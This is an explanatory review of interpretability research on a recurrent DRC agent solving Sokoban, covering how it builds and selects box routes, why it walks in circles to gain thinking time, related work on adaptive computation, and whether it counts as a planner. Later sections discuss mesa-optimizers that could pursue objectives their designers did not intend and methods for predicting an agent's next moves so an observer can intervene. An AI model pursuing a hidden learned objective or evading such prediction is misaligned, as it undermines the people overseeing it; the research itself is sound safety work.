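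This also explains why the benefit levels off. Once the fragments have met and the network has settled on one direction for each square, further ticks mostly maintain the same plan. They also can't complete a route that fades before its ends meet. The solve rates are consistent with this explanation. Six thinking steps raise the solve rate on hard levels from 42.8% to 49.7%, a larger gain than on medium levels, but hard levels also have many more failures to fix. The extra steps remove a net 12% of failures on hard levels, compared with 20% on medium ones, so a larger share of the hard failures seem to have causes other than a lack of time.

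This mechanism doesn't explain everything the network does. Moving an obstacle or the agent by one square sometimes changes which plan wins, for no apparent reason. Fragments also tend to grow towards boxes and targets instead of in every direction, but only when the box and target are within about 10 to 15 squares of each other. The researchers suspect that the unlabelled channels contain rules of thumb that strengthen or weaken particular routes, especially on difficult levels.

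The researchers also studied only one network in depth. In simpler checks on four others, trained from different random starting weights, they found the winner-takes-all pattern in most but not all. They expect other DRC(3,3) networks trained on Sokoban to work in much the same way, since several teams have trained such networks and found similar abilities, but they acknowledge they can't prove it. A transformer or a ResNet might solve the same levels quite differently.

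The largest gap in the explanation is how the network orders the boxes. It lays out a route for each box separately, and the researchers can't yet explain how or when it switches from one box to another. Sometimes the agent moves one box partway, turns to a second, then returns to the first, which saves walking. Yet many of the failures that thinking steps fix come from pushing boxes in the wrong order. In the level with boxes A, B and C, the extra time changed which box the agent pushed first, and route-building alone does not explain this.

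## Why does the agent walk in circles before it starts?

An experimenter can give the DRC more time by holding it at the starting position, but on some levels the agent delays by itself. It walks a few squares, comes back to where it was, and only then heads for the first box. The walk leaves the board unchanged, and each step lowers the score by 0.1 points. Taufeeque and colleagues call this behaviour pacing. They argue that most of these walks are useful and not just clumsy habits left over from training, because each step gives the network three more ticks of computation before it pushes anything.

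Taufeeque and colleagues counted these walks by looking for cycles, meaning sequences of steps that start and end in the same state of the game. When the agent paces, it completes a cycle without touching a box. After merging overlapping cycles, they had 13,702 from the medium validation levels. Most start within the first five steps of a level. In their conference slides, they report a median starting step of 4 and a mean of 8.3, so a minority start much later. The early timing makes sense if the agent needs time to plan, since the network is still working out its routes and a single push can make the level unsolvable.

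### The plan when a cycle starts

If cycles give the network time to finish a plan, the plan should be worse than usual when a cycle starts and then improve quickly. The researchers tested this on the hard levels with their box-direction probe, which reads the planned box routes from the hidden state. Because plans also improve as a level goes on, they paired each step in a cycle with a non-cycle step from the same point in a random episode.

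| Hard levels | In a cycle | Not in a cycle |
|---|---|---|
| F1 of the plan (at the first step of a cycle) | 51.1 | 68.1 |
| Rise in F1 per step | 0.96 | 0.60 |
| Growth of the plan per step, in squares | 2.03 | 1.37 |

The plan is much worse at the start of a cycle and improves 60% faster. The difference in speed is similar on medium levels, at 1.40 points per step against 0.84.

The low starting score is better evidence than the faster improvement. A bad plan has more room to improve, and the comparison matched steps by time but not by plan quality. The difference in speed might shrink or disappear if cycles were compared with other moments when the plan was equally bad. The network runs three ticks per step whether or not the agent is walking in a circle, so there is no reason for a cycle to speed up the computation itself.

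The cycles also don't bring the plan up to the usual quality. At an advantage of 0.36 points per step, closing a 17-point gap would take almost 50 steps. The agent therefore seems to pace on levels that are unusually difficult for it, and often starts pushing while its plan is still worse than average.

### Replacing the walk with waiting

These measurements show only that bad plans and cycles occur together. To test whether the agent needs the time it spends circling, Taufeeque and colleagues gave it six thinking steps at the start of each level. About 75% of the cycles in the first five steps disappeared. For the smaller DRC(1,1), which also paces, just over 60% disappeared.

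Taufeeque and colleagues also intervened just as a cycle was about to begin. If the agent would have walked in a circle for N steps, they held it in place for N thinking steps and then let it continue. In a summary of an earlier version of the work, they report that this removed 82% of the cycles. In at least 60% of levels, the agent then made the same moves for at least 30 steps as it had originally made after the cycle. The median solution on the training levels is 30 steps long, so 30 matching steps often cover most of the level.

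The result is good evidence that the walking itself contributes little. During a cycle the network's input shows the agent on several different squares, while during thinking steps the input is the same board every time, yet in most cases the network ends up with the same solution. Any interference with the hidden state could break up a cycle, but a random disturbance would be unlikely to put the agent on the same route for the next 30 steps. It might still do so on a level with only one sensible solution, and the researchers don't report how often another kind of disturbance leads to the same moves.

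### Making waiting cheaper

The original agent has no action for standing still (a no-op), so it has to make moves to gain time. The researchers trained new DRC(3,3) networks for 800 million steps with a no-op among the actions. The penalty for a move was always 0.1 points, while the penalty for the no-op was 0.1, 0.09, 0.07 or 0.05, depending on the network. If the agent walks in cycles to gain time, it should switch to the no-op when that has the smaller penalty, whereas the no-op's penalty should make no difference to cycles that are only mistakes.

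The agents did switch from cycles to no-ops. The smaller the penalty for a no-op, the more often they used it, while the total number of steps spent on cycles and no-ops stayed about the same or fell slightly. The researchers excluded everything after the agent had placed its last box, for reasons related to lost levels.

The networks in this experiment solved between 60% and 70% of the medium levels. Taufeeque and colleagues describe this as similar performance, but a range of ten percentage points is twice the original network's gain from six thinking steps. With three training runs per penalty setting, it is hard to tell how much of the difference is noise. The shift from walking to standing still is nevertheless the best evidence that training favours the delay, because the new agents could use a step for either one and increasingly chose the one with the smaller penalty.

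### Loops with other causes

Some cycles are probably accidents. About a quarter of the early ones still occur when the network takes six extra thinking steps before acting, and during some cycles the plan improves no faster than usual. A quarter is only a rough estimate of the accidental share, because some of the remaining cycles may be on levels that need more than six extra steps.

The agent may also circle because it sets off with a half-finished plan and turns back when the network revises it. The researchers do not test this explanation separately, but the agent did something like this in the level with two equally good paths to a box. Turning back this way also produces a cycle, usually early in the level and when the plan is poor. Thinking steps would remove these cycles too, because the network would settle on a direction before the agent moved.

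Most of the evidence fits both explanations. The retraining experiment favours pacing, since it shows that agents learn to stand still when doing so carries little penalty. But it doesn't prove that the original agent walks in circles for the same reason. A network with a low-penalty no-op might learn to wait in situations where the original network sets off too early. Under both explanations, the network gets more ticks and uses them to improve its plan. It remains uncertain whether training reinforced the cycles because of those ticks.

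The researchers also trained a probe to detect from the hidden state whether the agent is in a cycle. It reached an F1 of only 31.0, compared with 12.8 for always answering yes. They conclude that the network probably does not represent whether it is in a cycle. A failed probe is weak evidence, but the result fits the idea that cycles arise from unfinished routes, without a separate internal command to pause.

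Cycles have a different cause once the agent has made a level unsolvable. It then often walks in circles until the time runs out, and more thinking would not help. The researchers excluded the end of each episode in the retraining experiment because the time limit would otherwise have largely determined the number of cycles. If the agent can't earn any more points, every move carries the same penalty, so circling is no worse than anything else it could do.

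In one level, the agent also repeats itself while moving boxes. It pushes a box onto a target, pushes it off, pushes another box onto the same target, and starts again. The two boxes need different targets, but the agent never finds the right assignment. Taufeeque and colleagues say this rarely happens.

### Does the delay pay?

Training could only have reinforced pacing if the delay brings in more reward than it costs. Suppose the agent can solve a level in 40 steps, and that an episode lasts 120 steps if it fails. A delay of six steps costs 0.6 points. Solving the level is worth 10 points for finishing, 1 for the last box, and 0.1 for each of the 80 steps that a failed episode would still run:

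$$10 + 1 + 0.1 \times 80 = 19, \qquad \frac{0.6}{19} \approx 0.03$$

By a rough calculation that ignores discounting, the delay is worthwhile if it raises the chance of solving the level by more than about 3 percentage points. The time limit makes little difference. It varied at random between 91 and 120 steps in training, and at 91 steps the threshold is still only 3.7 percentage points.

On medium levels, six thinking steps raise the solve rate by 4.7 points, above this threshold. But the network trained only on unfiltered levels, and it solves 99.3% of those in testing. Even if a delay fixed every remaining failure, it would add only 0.7 points to the solve rate, or about 0.13 points of reward per level. Pausing on every level would therefore lose reward, so the agent has to pause mainly on levels it might otherwise fail.

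Discounting makes this requirement much stricter. With a discount of 3% per step, a six-step delay shrinks all later rewards to 83% of their value. In the table below, the agent places its boxes at steps 10, 20, 30 and 40 if it solves the level, and only the first three if it fails.

| Total reward | Acts immediately | Waits six steps |
|---|---|---|
| Solved, without discounting | 10.0 | 9.4 |
| Failed, without discounting | −9.0 | −9.0 |
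| Solved, with discounting | 2.74 | 1.73 |
| Failed, with discounting | −1.51 | −1.80 |

With discounting, an agent that would solve the level half the time has to raise its chance to 68% for the delay to be worthwhile. An agent with a 75% chance would have to raise it to 99%, while one that would otherwise certainly fail needs only an 8% chance.

These numbers depend on the invented timetable, and they count only the levels that the delay rescues, not the later detours it can save. Still, they suggest that pacing is worthwhile only when the agent would otherwise probably ruin the level, which fits the poor plans at the start of cycles.

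They also suggest why thinking steps still help an agent that can pace. The solve rate counts a level solved in 46 steps the same as one solved in 40, but in training the slower solution earns less discounted reward. An agent that maximised its discounted reward would therefore skip many delays that would help it solve more levels. Some of the agent's haste may come from the reward scheme rather than from a failure to notice that it needs more time.

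Discounting may also explain why the retrained agents did not wait longer when no-ops carried a smaller penalty. In the example, halving the penalty for a waiting step reduces the total return lost to that step by only about a quarter, because the step still delays every later reward.

### When does reward alone lead to thinking?

Pacing is an example of a more general puzzle. Why would an algorithm that only reinforces rewarded actions produce thinking, which earns no reward and changes nothing in the environment? Hanna and Corrado (2025) study this question in *When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?*, using a model they call a thought MDP. An MDP, or Markov decision process, is the standard mathematical description of a reinforcement learning task. It specifies the possible states, the actions, what follows from each action, and the rewards.

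A thought MDP adds a thought state $\tau$. At each step, the agent either acts in the environment or takes a thought action, which changes $\tau$ but leaves the environment as it was and earns no reward. The policy depends on both the environment's state $s$ and $\tau$, so a thought action can change what the agent does next.

Hanna and Corrado first prove that the best possible policy never thinks. If a policy took $k$ thoughts and then acted, the thoughts would only delay the reward, multiplying its value by $\gamma^k$, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. A policy that took the same action immediately would do better, so the original policy can't be the best.

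Thinking can therefore be useful only while the policy is imperfect. When a standard learning algorithm improves the policy, it chooses a thought that leads from $\tau$ to $\tau'$ if

$$\gamma\, v(s, \tau') > q(s, \tau, a) \quad \text{for every action } a$$

Here $v(s, \tau')$ is the reward the agent can expect after the thought, and $q(s, \tau, a)$ is what it can expect if it takes action $a$ now. For a thought to be worthwhile, the agent has to behave better in the new thought state, by enough to make up for the delay. It should stop thinking when one more thought would no longer do this. With the DRC's discount factor of 0.97, six thoughts would have to raise the expected reward by about 20%, even if thinking itself had no penalty.

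In one illustration, an agent in a corridor of ten squares has two thought states, one in which it walks away from the goal and one in which it walks towards it. After one round of learning, it switches to the second state before moving. After four rounds, it walks directly to the goal from nearby squares but still thinks first when it is far away. After ten rounds, it has learned the right moves in both thought states and no longer thinks before moving.

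Thinking therefore emerges if, before training, the policy already contains better behaviour that a thought can bring out. Hanna and Corrado tested this on a 5 × 5 grid. They first trained a network to go to one corner after producing the symbol A and to the opposite corner after producing B. Then they rewarded it only for visiting both corners in order. The network learned to produce A, walk to the first corner, produce B and walk to the second. It learned much faster than a copy that could not produce the symbols, and networks without the earlier training learned nothing. Language models fit the same description, because training on text has already given them useful behaviour that intermediate steps can bring out. All eleven language models that Hanna and Corrado tested added numbers far more accurately when the prompt included the partial sums.

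In a thought MDP, the thought state stays the same while the agent acts, but the DRC's hidden state changes at every step, so the network also computes while the agent walks towards a box. The agent needs to pace only if it has no useful and safe move to make in the meantime. The DRC also started with random weights, so at first it had no useful behaviour that a pause could bring out. It had to learn to improve its plan over several ticks before extra ticks could help. This fits the finding that extra thinking steps already helped after 3.5% of training, but nobody has reported when pacing first appeared.

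Two of Hanna and Corrado's assumptions don't hold everywhere in Sokoban. The first is that no reward is negative, because an agent might otherwise think just to delay a penalty. Walking in circles doesn't avoid Sokoban's step penalty, since every step incurs it, but it could delay a larger penalty, such as the one for pushing a box off a target. The second assumption is that the agent can always reach some positive reward, because otherwise it would have no reason to prefer acting over thinking. This assumption fails in a lost level, and the agent does walk in circles there.

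### Networks with a halting unit

The DRC's design fixes the number of ticks per step, so the agent has to take extra steps to get more computing time. Designers can instead let a network control this number directly. Graves (2016), in *Adaptive Computation Time for Recurrent Neural Networks*, added a halting unit, an extra output that controls when the network stops computing and moves on to the next step.

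At each internal step $n$, the unit produces a halting score $h_n$ between 0 and 1. The network adds up the scores and stops at the first step $N$ where the total reaches $1 - \varepsilon$, with $\varepsilon$ a small number such as 0.01. Without any further pressure, the network could compute for as long as possible whenever this helped even slightly. Training therefore also minimises a ponder cost:

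$$\rho = N + R, \qquad R = 1 - \sum_{n=1}^{N-1} h_n$$

For example, if the scores are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.7, the total passes 0.99 at the third step. The remainder $R$ is 1 − 0.4 = 0.6, and the ponder cost is 3 + 0.6 = 3.6. The cost includes $R$ because $N$ changes only in whole numbers, so training can't reduce $N$ by small adjustments. *Spatially Adaptive Computation Time for Residual Networks* (2016), which applies the method to image networks, explains that reducing the ponder cost raises the earlier halting scores, which makes the network more likely to stop sooner.

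The designer chooses a constant that sets how much the ponder cost counts compared with errors in the task. In Sokoban, the step penalty and the discount unintentionally play a similar role. They penalize computing time, because the DRC has to use up steps to get extra ticks.

### Choosing between moving and imagining

A model from neuroscience has a more direct trade-off between thinking and acting. In *A recurrent network model of planning explains hippocampal replay and human behavior*, Jensen, Hennequin and Mattar (2024) trained a recurrent network to navigate small mazes and compared it with 94 people on the same task. Each maze was a 4 × 4 grid with a hidden goal. Players had 20 seconds to reach the goal as many times as possible, and were moved to a random square each time they reached it.

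At each decision, the network could either move, which took 400 milliseconds of simulated time, or imagine a route of up to eight moves, which took 120 milliseconds. It imagined routes using a learned world model, and its next decision took as input the imagined moves and whether they reached the goal. The researchers did not specify when it should imagine a route. An imagined route, or rollout, takes as long as 0.3 moves, so rollouts reduce the total time if they save more than 0.3 moves each on average.

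The trained network used about 30% of its decisions for rollouts, or simulated routes. It ran more of them when it was far from the goal and just after it had jumped to a new square, and people also took longer to think in these situations. Across individual decisions, the correlation between people's thinking time and the network's probability of choosing a rollout was 0.19, which is well above chance but not strong. Distance to the goal alone had a correlation of 0.27 with people's thinking time, and controlling for distance reduced the network's correlation to 0.07. Most of the similarity therefore comes from long routes taking longer to plan.

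Their tests on the network itself are more convincing. It collected fewer rewards when they prevented it from using rollouts, and also when they kept the number of rollouts the same but shuffled their timing. So the network benefits from thinking at the right moments as well as from thinking more. Nobody has reported a comparable test on the DRC, which would give it as many thinking steps as it normally spends pacing, but at random times. If pacing is well timed, the agent should solve fewer levels that way.

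The network also gained much less from rollouts when the researchers withheld the rollouts' results, even though it ran the same number of internal steps. The DRC, by contrast, gets no imagined routes as input and improves its plan just by running for longer.

### Agents that learn when to stop

Researchers have recently let agents directly control how long they compute. The robot policy in *LoopVLA* (2026) refines a proposed action several times and assigns each version a probability of being the right one to stop at. It can either run all the steps and use the most probable version, even if it isn't the last, or stop early once the sum of the probabilities reaches a chosen threshold.

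Salla and Stepputtis (2026), in *Learning When to Think*, trained the decision to stop with the same reward as the agent's actions. Their network can refine its internal state up to eight times before each action. After each refinement $d$, it produces a probability $h_d$ of stopping there. The probability of stopping at step $d$ and then taking action $a$ is

$$p(a, d \mid s) = h_d \prod_{j<d} (1 - h_j)\; \pi_d(a \mid s)$$

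where $\pi_d$ is the policy after $d$ refinements. (At the eighth step, the network has to stop.) If the agent then earns more reward than expected, training makes the whole combination more likely, including the decisions to continue. A small penalty on the expected number of steps discourages unnecessary computation.

There is also a proof of why varying the number of steps can help. Suppose one decision in ten is hard and needs eight steps, while the others need only one. An agent that can tell them apart needs 1.7 steps on average. If it instead averages 1.7 steps on easy and hard decisions alike, it gets at most about a fifth of the possible benefit on the hard ones. An agent that paces on every Sokoban level would waste time in the same way. The proof assumes that the agent can recognise the hard decisions, which it has to learn to do.

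The results are mixed. Across twelve tasks, mostly simulated robots and mazes, the agent used 3.3 steps on average. On seven tasks it earned a higher mean reward than the best policy with a fixed number of steps, on four it earned a lower one, and on one they tied. Only three of the seven wins were statistically significant. On a task about rare events, a policy that always stopped after one step did clearly better. On FourRooms, a maze task, the agent did worse than a comparable fixed policy at all twenty training settings tested. A version of Graves's method did better there, although it earned similar rewards on most other tasks and used more steps.

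Some of the gains may come from computing more, rather than from choosing when to do it. On a task where a robot arm picks up a cube, learned stopping raised the reward from 0.421 to 0.472, but it also raised the average number of computing steps from 1 to 3.6. A separately trained policy that always used four steps reached 0.491.

To test whether the agent spends its steps where they matter, the researchers forced it to stop after one step on the decisions where it would have computed longest. Its reward fell by an average of 0.089 across the nine tasks where it had beaten the fixed policy with the same eight-step limit, compared with 0.043 when they cut short the same number of random decisions. But cutting short a long computation also removes more steps. When they removed the same number of steps in both cases, the difference shrank from 0.046 to 0.012. The agent seems to compute longer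 where extra steps help, but the advantage is small. Salla and Stepputtis suggest a cleaner test, which would keep the total number of steps the same and reassign them to different decisions.

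## Is this planning, search or heuristics, and does the agent have a goal of its own?

The DRC improves its routes while it waits, and it acts on them. Whether this counts as planning depends partly on what the network computes and partly on how "planning" is defined, and the research teams define it differently.

### Definitions of planning

Older definitions of planning require an explicit world model. Under these definitions, an agent plans if it uses the model to predict where its actions would lead and then takes the action with the best long-term result. MuZero and the imagination-augmented agent both qualify. The DRC does not, however well it plays, because it was designed without a separate simulator.

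Guez and colleagues object that such definitions focus on the mechanism and leave out the foresight it produces. They ask whether it would make sense to deny that a network plans if it had learned to imitate a planning program almost perfectly. They judge whether an agent plans by its behaviour. A planner should cope with unfamiliar situations, because it can work out the value of its current position without having learned the value of every possible position. It should learn from little data, since the rules of a game are easier to learn than the values of all its positions. It should also play better with more time.

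By this standard the DRC plans. It does well on new levels after training on relatively few, copes with extra boxes, and benefits from thinking steps.

But some networks that few people would call planners also meet the standard. The maze network from Bansal's team does well on the same tests, yet it seems to use something close to dead-end filling, which never considers a sequence of moves. The standard can also be too strict. Interventions by Jenner and colleagues suggest that Leela's network looks several moves ahead, even though it can't use extra time at all.

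Bush and colleagues also worry that something other than planning could produce planning-like behaviour, so they look inside the network. But they drop the requirement for an explicit model. They say an agent plans if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and chooses its actions under their influence, regardless of how it makes the predictions.

Their probes and edits are good evidence that the DRC forms plans and follows them. The decoded plans often contain flaws, such as a missing arrow, but usually connect boxes to targets. The evidence that the network evaluates its plans is weaker, and the researchers describe it only as suggestive. It consists of example levels where the decoded plan first shows an obvious route, then switches to a longer one because the first is blocked, or changes which target a box goes to.

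In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues separated having a plan from searching for one. They define a plan as a sequence of future actions. A network causally represents its plan if a simple model $m$, such as a probe, can predict a later action $a_k$ from the current hidden state $z_t$ and the state $s_k$ that the game will have reached by then:

$$a_k \approx m(z_t, s_k)$$

Editing $z_t$ must also change the later actions in the way $m$ predicts.

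Because $m$ receives the later state of the game, the network doesn't have to store its moves in order. A map of arrows can be enough, since the arrow under a box gives the direction of its next push, but the map doesn't give the order in which to push the boxes. The agent's own route could supply that order, but edits to that route worked much less reliably than edits to the box routes. The DRC clearly has a causal representation of where the boxes will go, though it is less clear that it represents a complete sequence of actions.

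The 2024 definition of search is generating several complete or partial plans, evaluating their predicted outcomes and choosing the plan with the highest value. An agent could form a plan without searching, for example by gradually improving a single route.

### The dispute over search

In their 2024 paper, Taufeeque and colleagues conclude, with low confidence, that the DRC does not search in this sense. They saw the decoded plan change over time, but they did not find two competing plans at the same moment or any mechanism for choosing between them.

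They also trained probes to predict the network's estimate of its future reward, looking for values attached to different plans. Probes that read the whole board explained 97.7% to 99.7% of the variation in this estimate, depending on the layer, and were nearly as accurate when the activations were averaged over the board. Probes that read one square explained 41.0% to 79.2%, and their readings did not seem to correspond to the values of different plans. The researchers suspect that the whole-board probes were indirectly counting the squares the agent would still step on, which almost determines the remaining reward because every step has a penalty.

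Bush and colleagues, by contrast, see a strong resemblance to parallel bidirectional search. In their examples, several routes grow at once, forwards from boxes and backwards from targets. They are partly using "search" in a different sense. Extending routes for four boxes at the same time is parallel work, but it counts as search under the 2024 definition only if the network also compares alternatives.

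The 2025 analysis found such a comparison in the network the 2024 paper had studied. When a box had two equally good routes, both were active in the hidden state, and the competing directions inhibited each other until only one stayed active.

The earlier probes could easily have missed this. A direction probe outputs only the highest-scoring label for each square, so it shows one arrow even if two are active. Its training data also left out the first five steps of each episode, while the competition in the two-route example ended within two steps. The value probes learned to predict the value of the whole position, so they could have missed a score for a single route on a different scale.

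In an appendix to the 2025 paper, Taufeeque and colleagues list four parts that a search algorithm needs. The table roughly matches these parts to A\* and to the mechanisms they found in the DRC.

| Part | A\* | DRC |
|---|---|---|
| Representation of states | positions of the player and all boxes | the board, with future moves marked on its squares |
| Transition model | the rules of the game | kernels that extend a route to the next square, and negative activation at obstacles |
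| Rule for what to explore next | lowest sum of moves made and estimated moves left | extend all fragments at once, more strongly straight ahead than around corners |
| Value for choosing a plan | length of the route | activation, through competition between directions |

The DRC's transition model covers less than A\*'s. Its kernels encode that a box pushed right moves one square right, but the researchers have not identified a part that predicts the whole board after several boxes have moved. That matters in Sokoban because moving one box can block another. There is good evidence that the DRC chooses between routes for one box, but not that it compares different orders of moving the boxes, and finding the right order is often the difficult part of a level.

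The remaining dispute about single routes is mostly about definitions. The DRC searches among routes if "evaluating a predicted outcome" includes weakening a route because it runs into a wall, but probably doesn't if evaluation requires a separate estimate of how good each finished route is.

### Is activation a value?

Taufeeque and colleagues compare the activation of the path channels to a Q function, which gives the reward an agent can expect from taking a given action in a given state. Positive activation from targets and negative activation from obstacles spread along the routes, much as high and low expected reward would, and the network generally favours the direction with the strongest activation.

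The researchers point out that the comparison has limits. If we ignore the discount, a Q function that matched the training reward would rate a 13-square route 0.6 points lower than a 7-square one, because the longer route needs six more pushes. But in the experiment with two partly completed routes, the network kept the longer one when both were missing two squares. It also has a built-in preference for "down" over "right" that has no basis in the reward.

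They also make the stronger claim that the path channels do not capture a plan's length at all. Their own results on large boards make this doubtful, because activation there faded as a route grew, which would weaken the influence of a distant target much as a discount would. Activation therefore sometimes depends on length, though it is at best an inconsistent measure of it.

### The claim that the DRC is a mesa-optimizer

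If a network selects plans by some internal standard, that standard might differ from the reward used in training. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) call a system an optimizer if it internally searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score highly on an objective it explicitly represents. They call a trained model that is itself an optimizer a mesa-optimizer. Such a model could remain capable in new situations while pursuing an objective its designers did not intend.

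Taufeeque and colleagues claim that the DRC shows that agentic mesa-optimizers exist. Earlier work had argued that transformers solve regression problems internally, but Taufeeque and colleagues don't count this as agentic behaviour. Their evidence is the DRC's planning process and its path channels, which they interpret as a learned value function. They say this value function differs from the training reward because the reward includes a penalty of 0.1 for every step and the path channels don't, a difference they call benign.

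They describe a mesa-optimizer as an AI that learns to pursue goals through internal reasoning. This is looser than the original definition, which requires both search and an explicitly represented objective. The DRC fits the looser description fairly easily. Under the original definition, the 2024 paper's tentative conclusion about search would have ruled the network out. The competition between routes makes it plausible that the network does search, but an explicitly represented objective is harder to locate.

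Eight channels mostly mark the targets, but the board also shows where the targets are, and the network would need that information for almost any way of playing. The tendency to bring boxes to the targets comes from the kernels that start routes there and extend them. If this counts as explicitly representing an objective, any goal-directed network would seem to qualify. Researchers could look for stronger evidence by activating the target channels at an empty square and seeing whether the agent pushes a box there. If it did, and went around walls to do so, those channels would hold at least the location of its goal in a form that the rest of the network uses.

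The objective could also be in the network's reward estimate, which does reflect the step penalty. Taufeeque and colleagues think the output head probably calculates this estimate by counting active squares in the path channels. So the claim that the learned value omits the penalty applies only to the path channels. But the reward estimate guides training, and the agent doesn't use it to choose moves. If the DRC has an objective that controls its behaviour, the path channels are the better place to look for it.

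### Does the missing penalty show a different goal?

An algorithm can select short routes without measuring their length. Breadth-first search explores every position one move away, then every position two moves away, and so on, so the first route it finds to the target is the shortest. It never compares the lengths of routes, but we wouldn't conclude that length has no effect on which route it selects.

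The DRC may do something similar, since the shorter route usually connects first. On this reading, favouring the first connection is a heuristic for reducing the step penalty. The experiment with partly completed routes shows that the heuristic can fail, but breadth-first search would also fail if it started with a long route almost finished. The missing penalty is therefore weak evidence that the agent has a different goal. Stronger evidence would be the agent consistently giving up reward to achieve something else, in a level it could reach through its own play.

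The departure from the training reward is also small. In the example, the network loses 0.6 points, compared with the 10 it gets for finishing the level. The DRC could still be a mesa-optimizer, because a mesa-optimizer's objective may match the training reward, but it is a poor example of the danger that made the concept important.

The definition also doesn't require a wide range of goals. *a recurrent cnn finds maze paths by filling dead ends* describes its small maze network as technically a learned optimizer, since it can connect any two points, but says its range of goals is too limited for it to be of much use in studying more capable mesa-optimizers. The DRC has a harder task, with several boxes and mistakes it can't undo, but its goals are still all about putting boxes on targets. It can help researchers test methods for finding a learned objective, but it provides much less evidence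 about what objectives a more general agent would learn.

On balance, the DRC is a reasonable small-scale example of learned search. Calling it a mesa-optimizer is defensible under a loose definition, but there is little evidence that it has a goal of its own, distinct from the one it was rewarded for.

### New obstacles and patterned failures

The labels matter to an observer if they lead to different predictions. A planner should respond to a new obstacle by changing its route while keeping its destination. A set of heuristics should fail in situations that don't fit its rules, and should fail in similar ways when the situations are similar.

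Bush and colleagues present examples in which their network still plans in levels unlike those in training: levels with extra boxes and targets, with walls that appear or disappear during play, or with no agent on the board. The detour experiment in the 2024 paper is also consistent with planning, since the agent found a shorter route to the target once the researchers stopped imposing the detour. A fixed sequence of moves could not explain this, though rules that apply at each square might.

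The agent's failures also follow patterns. Long routes fade before they connect, and in one level the agent keeps trying to put two boxes on the same target. Taufeeque and colleagues relate the second failure to Sussman's anomaly, a problem known from planning programs of the 1970s. A program that works on one subgoal at a time can achieve the first, undo it to achieve the second, and then have to start again. Those programs were planning, so an agent can fail in patterned ways and still be planning. The patterns can show which parts of the problem its planning leaves out.

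An observer could therefore expect the DRC to take a short detour around a new wall, but should be less confident when success depends on which box goes first or which target each box gets.

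## Can an observer predict what such an agent will do?

An observer who knows the DRC's typical failures knows which kinds of level to worry about. To step in before a bad move, the observer also needs to predict what the agent will do next on the current board. In 2024, Chung and colleagues compared two ways of making such predictions, and theirs still seems to be the only direct comparison that includes a DRC.

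An observer can try to predict the agent's next action by reading its inner state, meaning whatever it computes while choosing that action, or by running a copy of the agent in a learned world model and seeing what it does there. The researchers compare reading the inner state to recording an animal's brain activity, and simulation to putting the animal in an artificial world and watching it.

### Four agents and two forecasts

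They trained four kinds of agent on Sokoban, each for 25 million steps:

| Agent | How it chooses a move | Inner state used for forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| MuZero | handcrafted tree search in a learned world model | the line of moves its search visited most |
| Thinker | learned world model, and it also learns how to search in it | all the lines of moves it imagined |
| DRC(3,3) | recurrent network, no world model | hidden state at every tick |
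| IMPALA | feed-forward network, no world model | output of its last convolutional layer |

IMPALA is a training method, which Taufeeque and colleagues also used for their DRC. Here, "IMPALA" means a feed-forward network trained with that method.

The researchers collected 50,000 transitions (single steps of play) from each trained agent and used them to train a separate network, the predictor. It received the current board $S_t$ and action $A_t$, with or without the extra information. They tested it on another 10,000 transitions from separate levels. The agents always took their most probable move, so their choices involved no chance.

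The predictor had two tasks. One was to name the agent's next five actions. For the other, the researchers painted a random empty square blue, and the predictor estimated the probability that the agent would stand on it within five steps:

$$P\big(\text{agent on blue at step } t+1 \text{ or } \dots \text{ or } t+5 \,\mid\, S_t, A_t\big)$$

The paint does not affect the game or the reward, so the task resembles situations where people care about something that had no role in the agent's training.

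A forecast of actions counted as correct only if all five were right. This is a strict measure. Even with just the four directions there are 4⁵ = 1,024 possible sequences, and one slip spoils the forecast. If errors were independent, 87% accuracy on five actions would mean

$$0.87^{1/5} \approx 0.97$$

or 97% on each action, while 40% on five would mean 83% on each. Real errors tend to come together, because an agent that takes an unexpected turn ends up on a different square, where the rest of the forecast no longer fits. In the extreme case, where every failed forecast has all five actions wrong, the accuracy per action would also be 87%. The true figure lies somewhere between 87% and 97%.

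### What the inner state adds

The predictor got all five of MuZero's next actions right 40% of the time when given only the board and the current action, and 87% of the time when also given MuZero's plan. Thinker's plans helped about as much. This is unsurprising, since both agents mostly act on the plans they make. The remaining errors may come from MuZero changing its plan, since it searches again after every move.

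Chung and colleagues plot the scores for the DRC and IMPALA without stating the numbers. In their paper, they call the improvement in action forecasts moderate for both agents, but in their conference slides they call it moderate for the DRC and minimal for IMPALA, which they say matches how much each agent plans.

The discrepancy matters because IMPALA can serve as a control. Its activations depend only on the current board, which the predictor already sees, so they can help the predictor only by giving it part of the agent's calculation in a form that is easier to learn from. The DRC's hidden state also contains results from earlier steps, which the board doesn't show. If both agents' activations help the predictor equally, the easier form could explain the DRC's whole improvement. A larger improvement for the DRC would suggest that its stored plan contributes. The researchers mention both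 explanations and leave the question to future work.

The hidden states did not help with the blue square at all. The researchers suggest that the networks ignore the square because it has no effect on the reward, but this is probably not the whole explanation.

The board already shows the predictor where the blue square is, so it needs only the agent's route from the hidden state. Bush and colleagues could read that route from their DRC square by square. The predictor's design may be part of the problem, because it compresses the board and the hidden state into separate lists of 128 numbers before combining them, so it can't look up the blue square on a map of the route.

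### Running a copy of the agent

For the simulations, the researchers trained a world model alongside each agent. A copy of the agent picks a move, the world model predicts the resulting board, and the copy picks its next move from that board, continuing for five steps. The predictor then receives this simulated future as extra input. One run is enough because neither the agent nor the world model behaves randomly.

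With this help, the forecasts for the DRC and IMPALA were better than the plan-based forecasts for MuZero and Thinker. They were also very good for the blue square, where hidden states had not helped. Sokoban suits this method because its rules are simple and the world model learned them almost perfectly. With a perfect model, the predictor would have nothing left to learn, because the copy would do exactly what the agent does.

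Chung and colleagues then made accurate simulation harder in three separate tests. In the first, they shrank the world model from 128 channels to 32, after which it sometimes showed the agent pushing a box through a wall. In the second, they made the game ignore the agent's action 25% of the time. In the third, they displayed the agent up to one square away from its true position. Forecasts of the agent's actions generally lost more accuracy when they were based on simulation than when they were based on the plans of MuZero and Thinker, but the results for the blue square were mixed.

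According to the slides, the inner-state method is more robust. But these tests used plans only for MuZero and Thinker, and simulation only for the DRC and IMPALA, so the agent changed along with the method. The tests don't show whether reading the DRC's hidden state would work better than simulating it in a poor world model. Each test also used only one trained agent of each kind.

Some of the lost accuracy was unavoidable. If a quarter of all actions have no effect in the game, the chance that five in a row all work is 0.75⁵, or about 24%. A world model that predicts the result of every action as if it worked will therefore get the board wrong in most five-step forecasts, however well it has learned the other rules.

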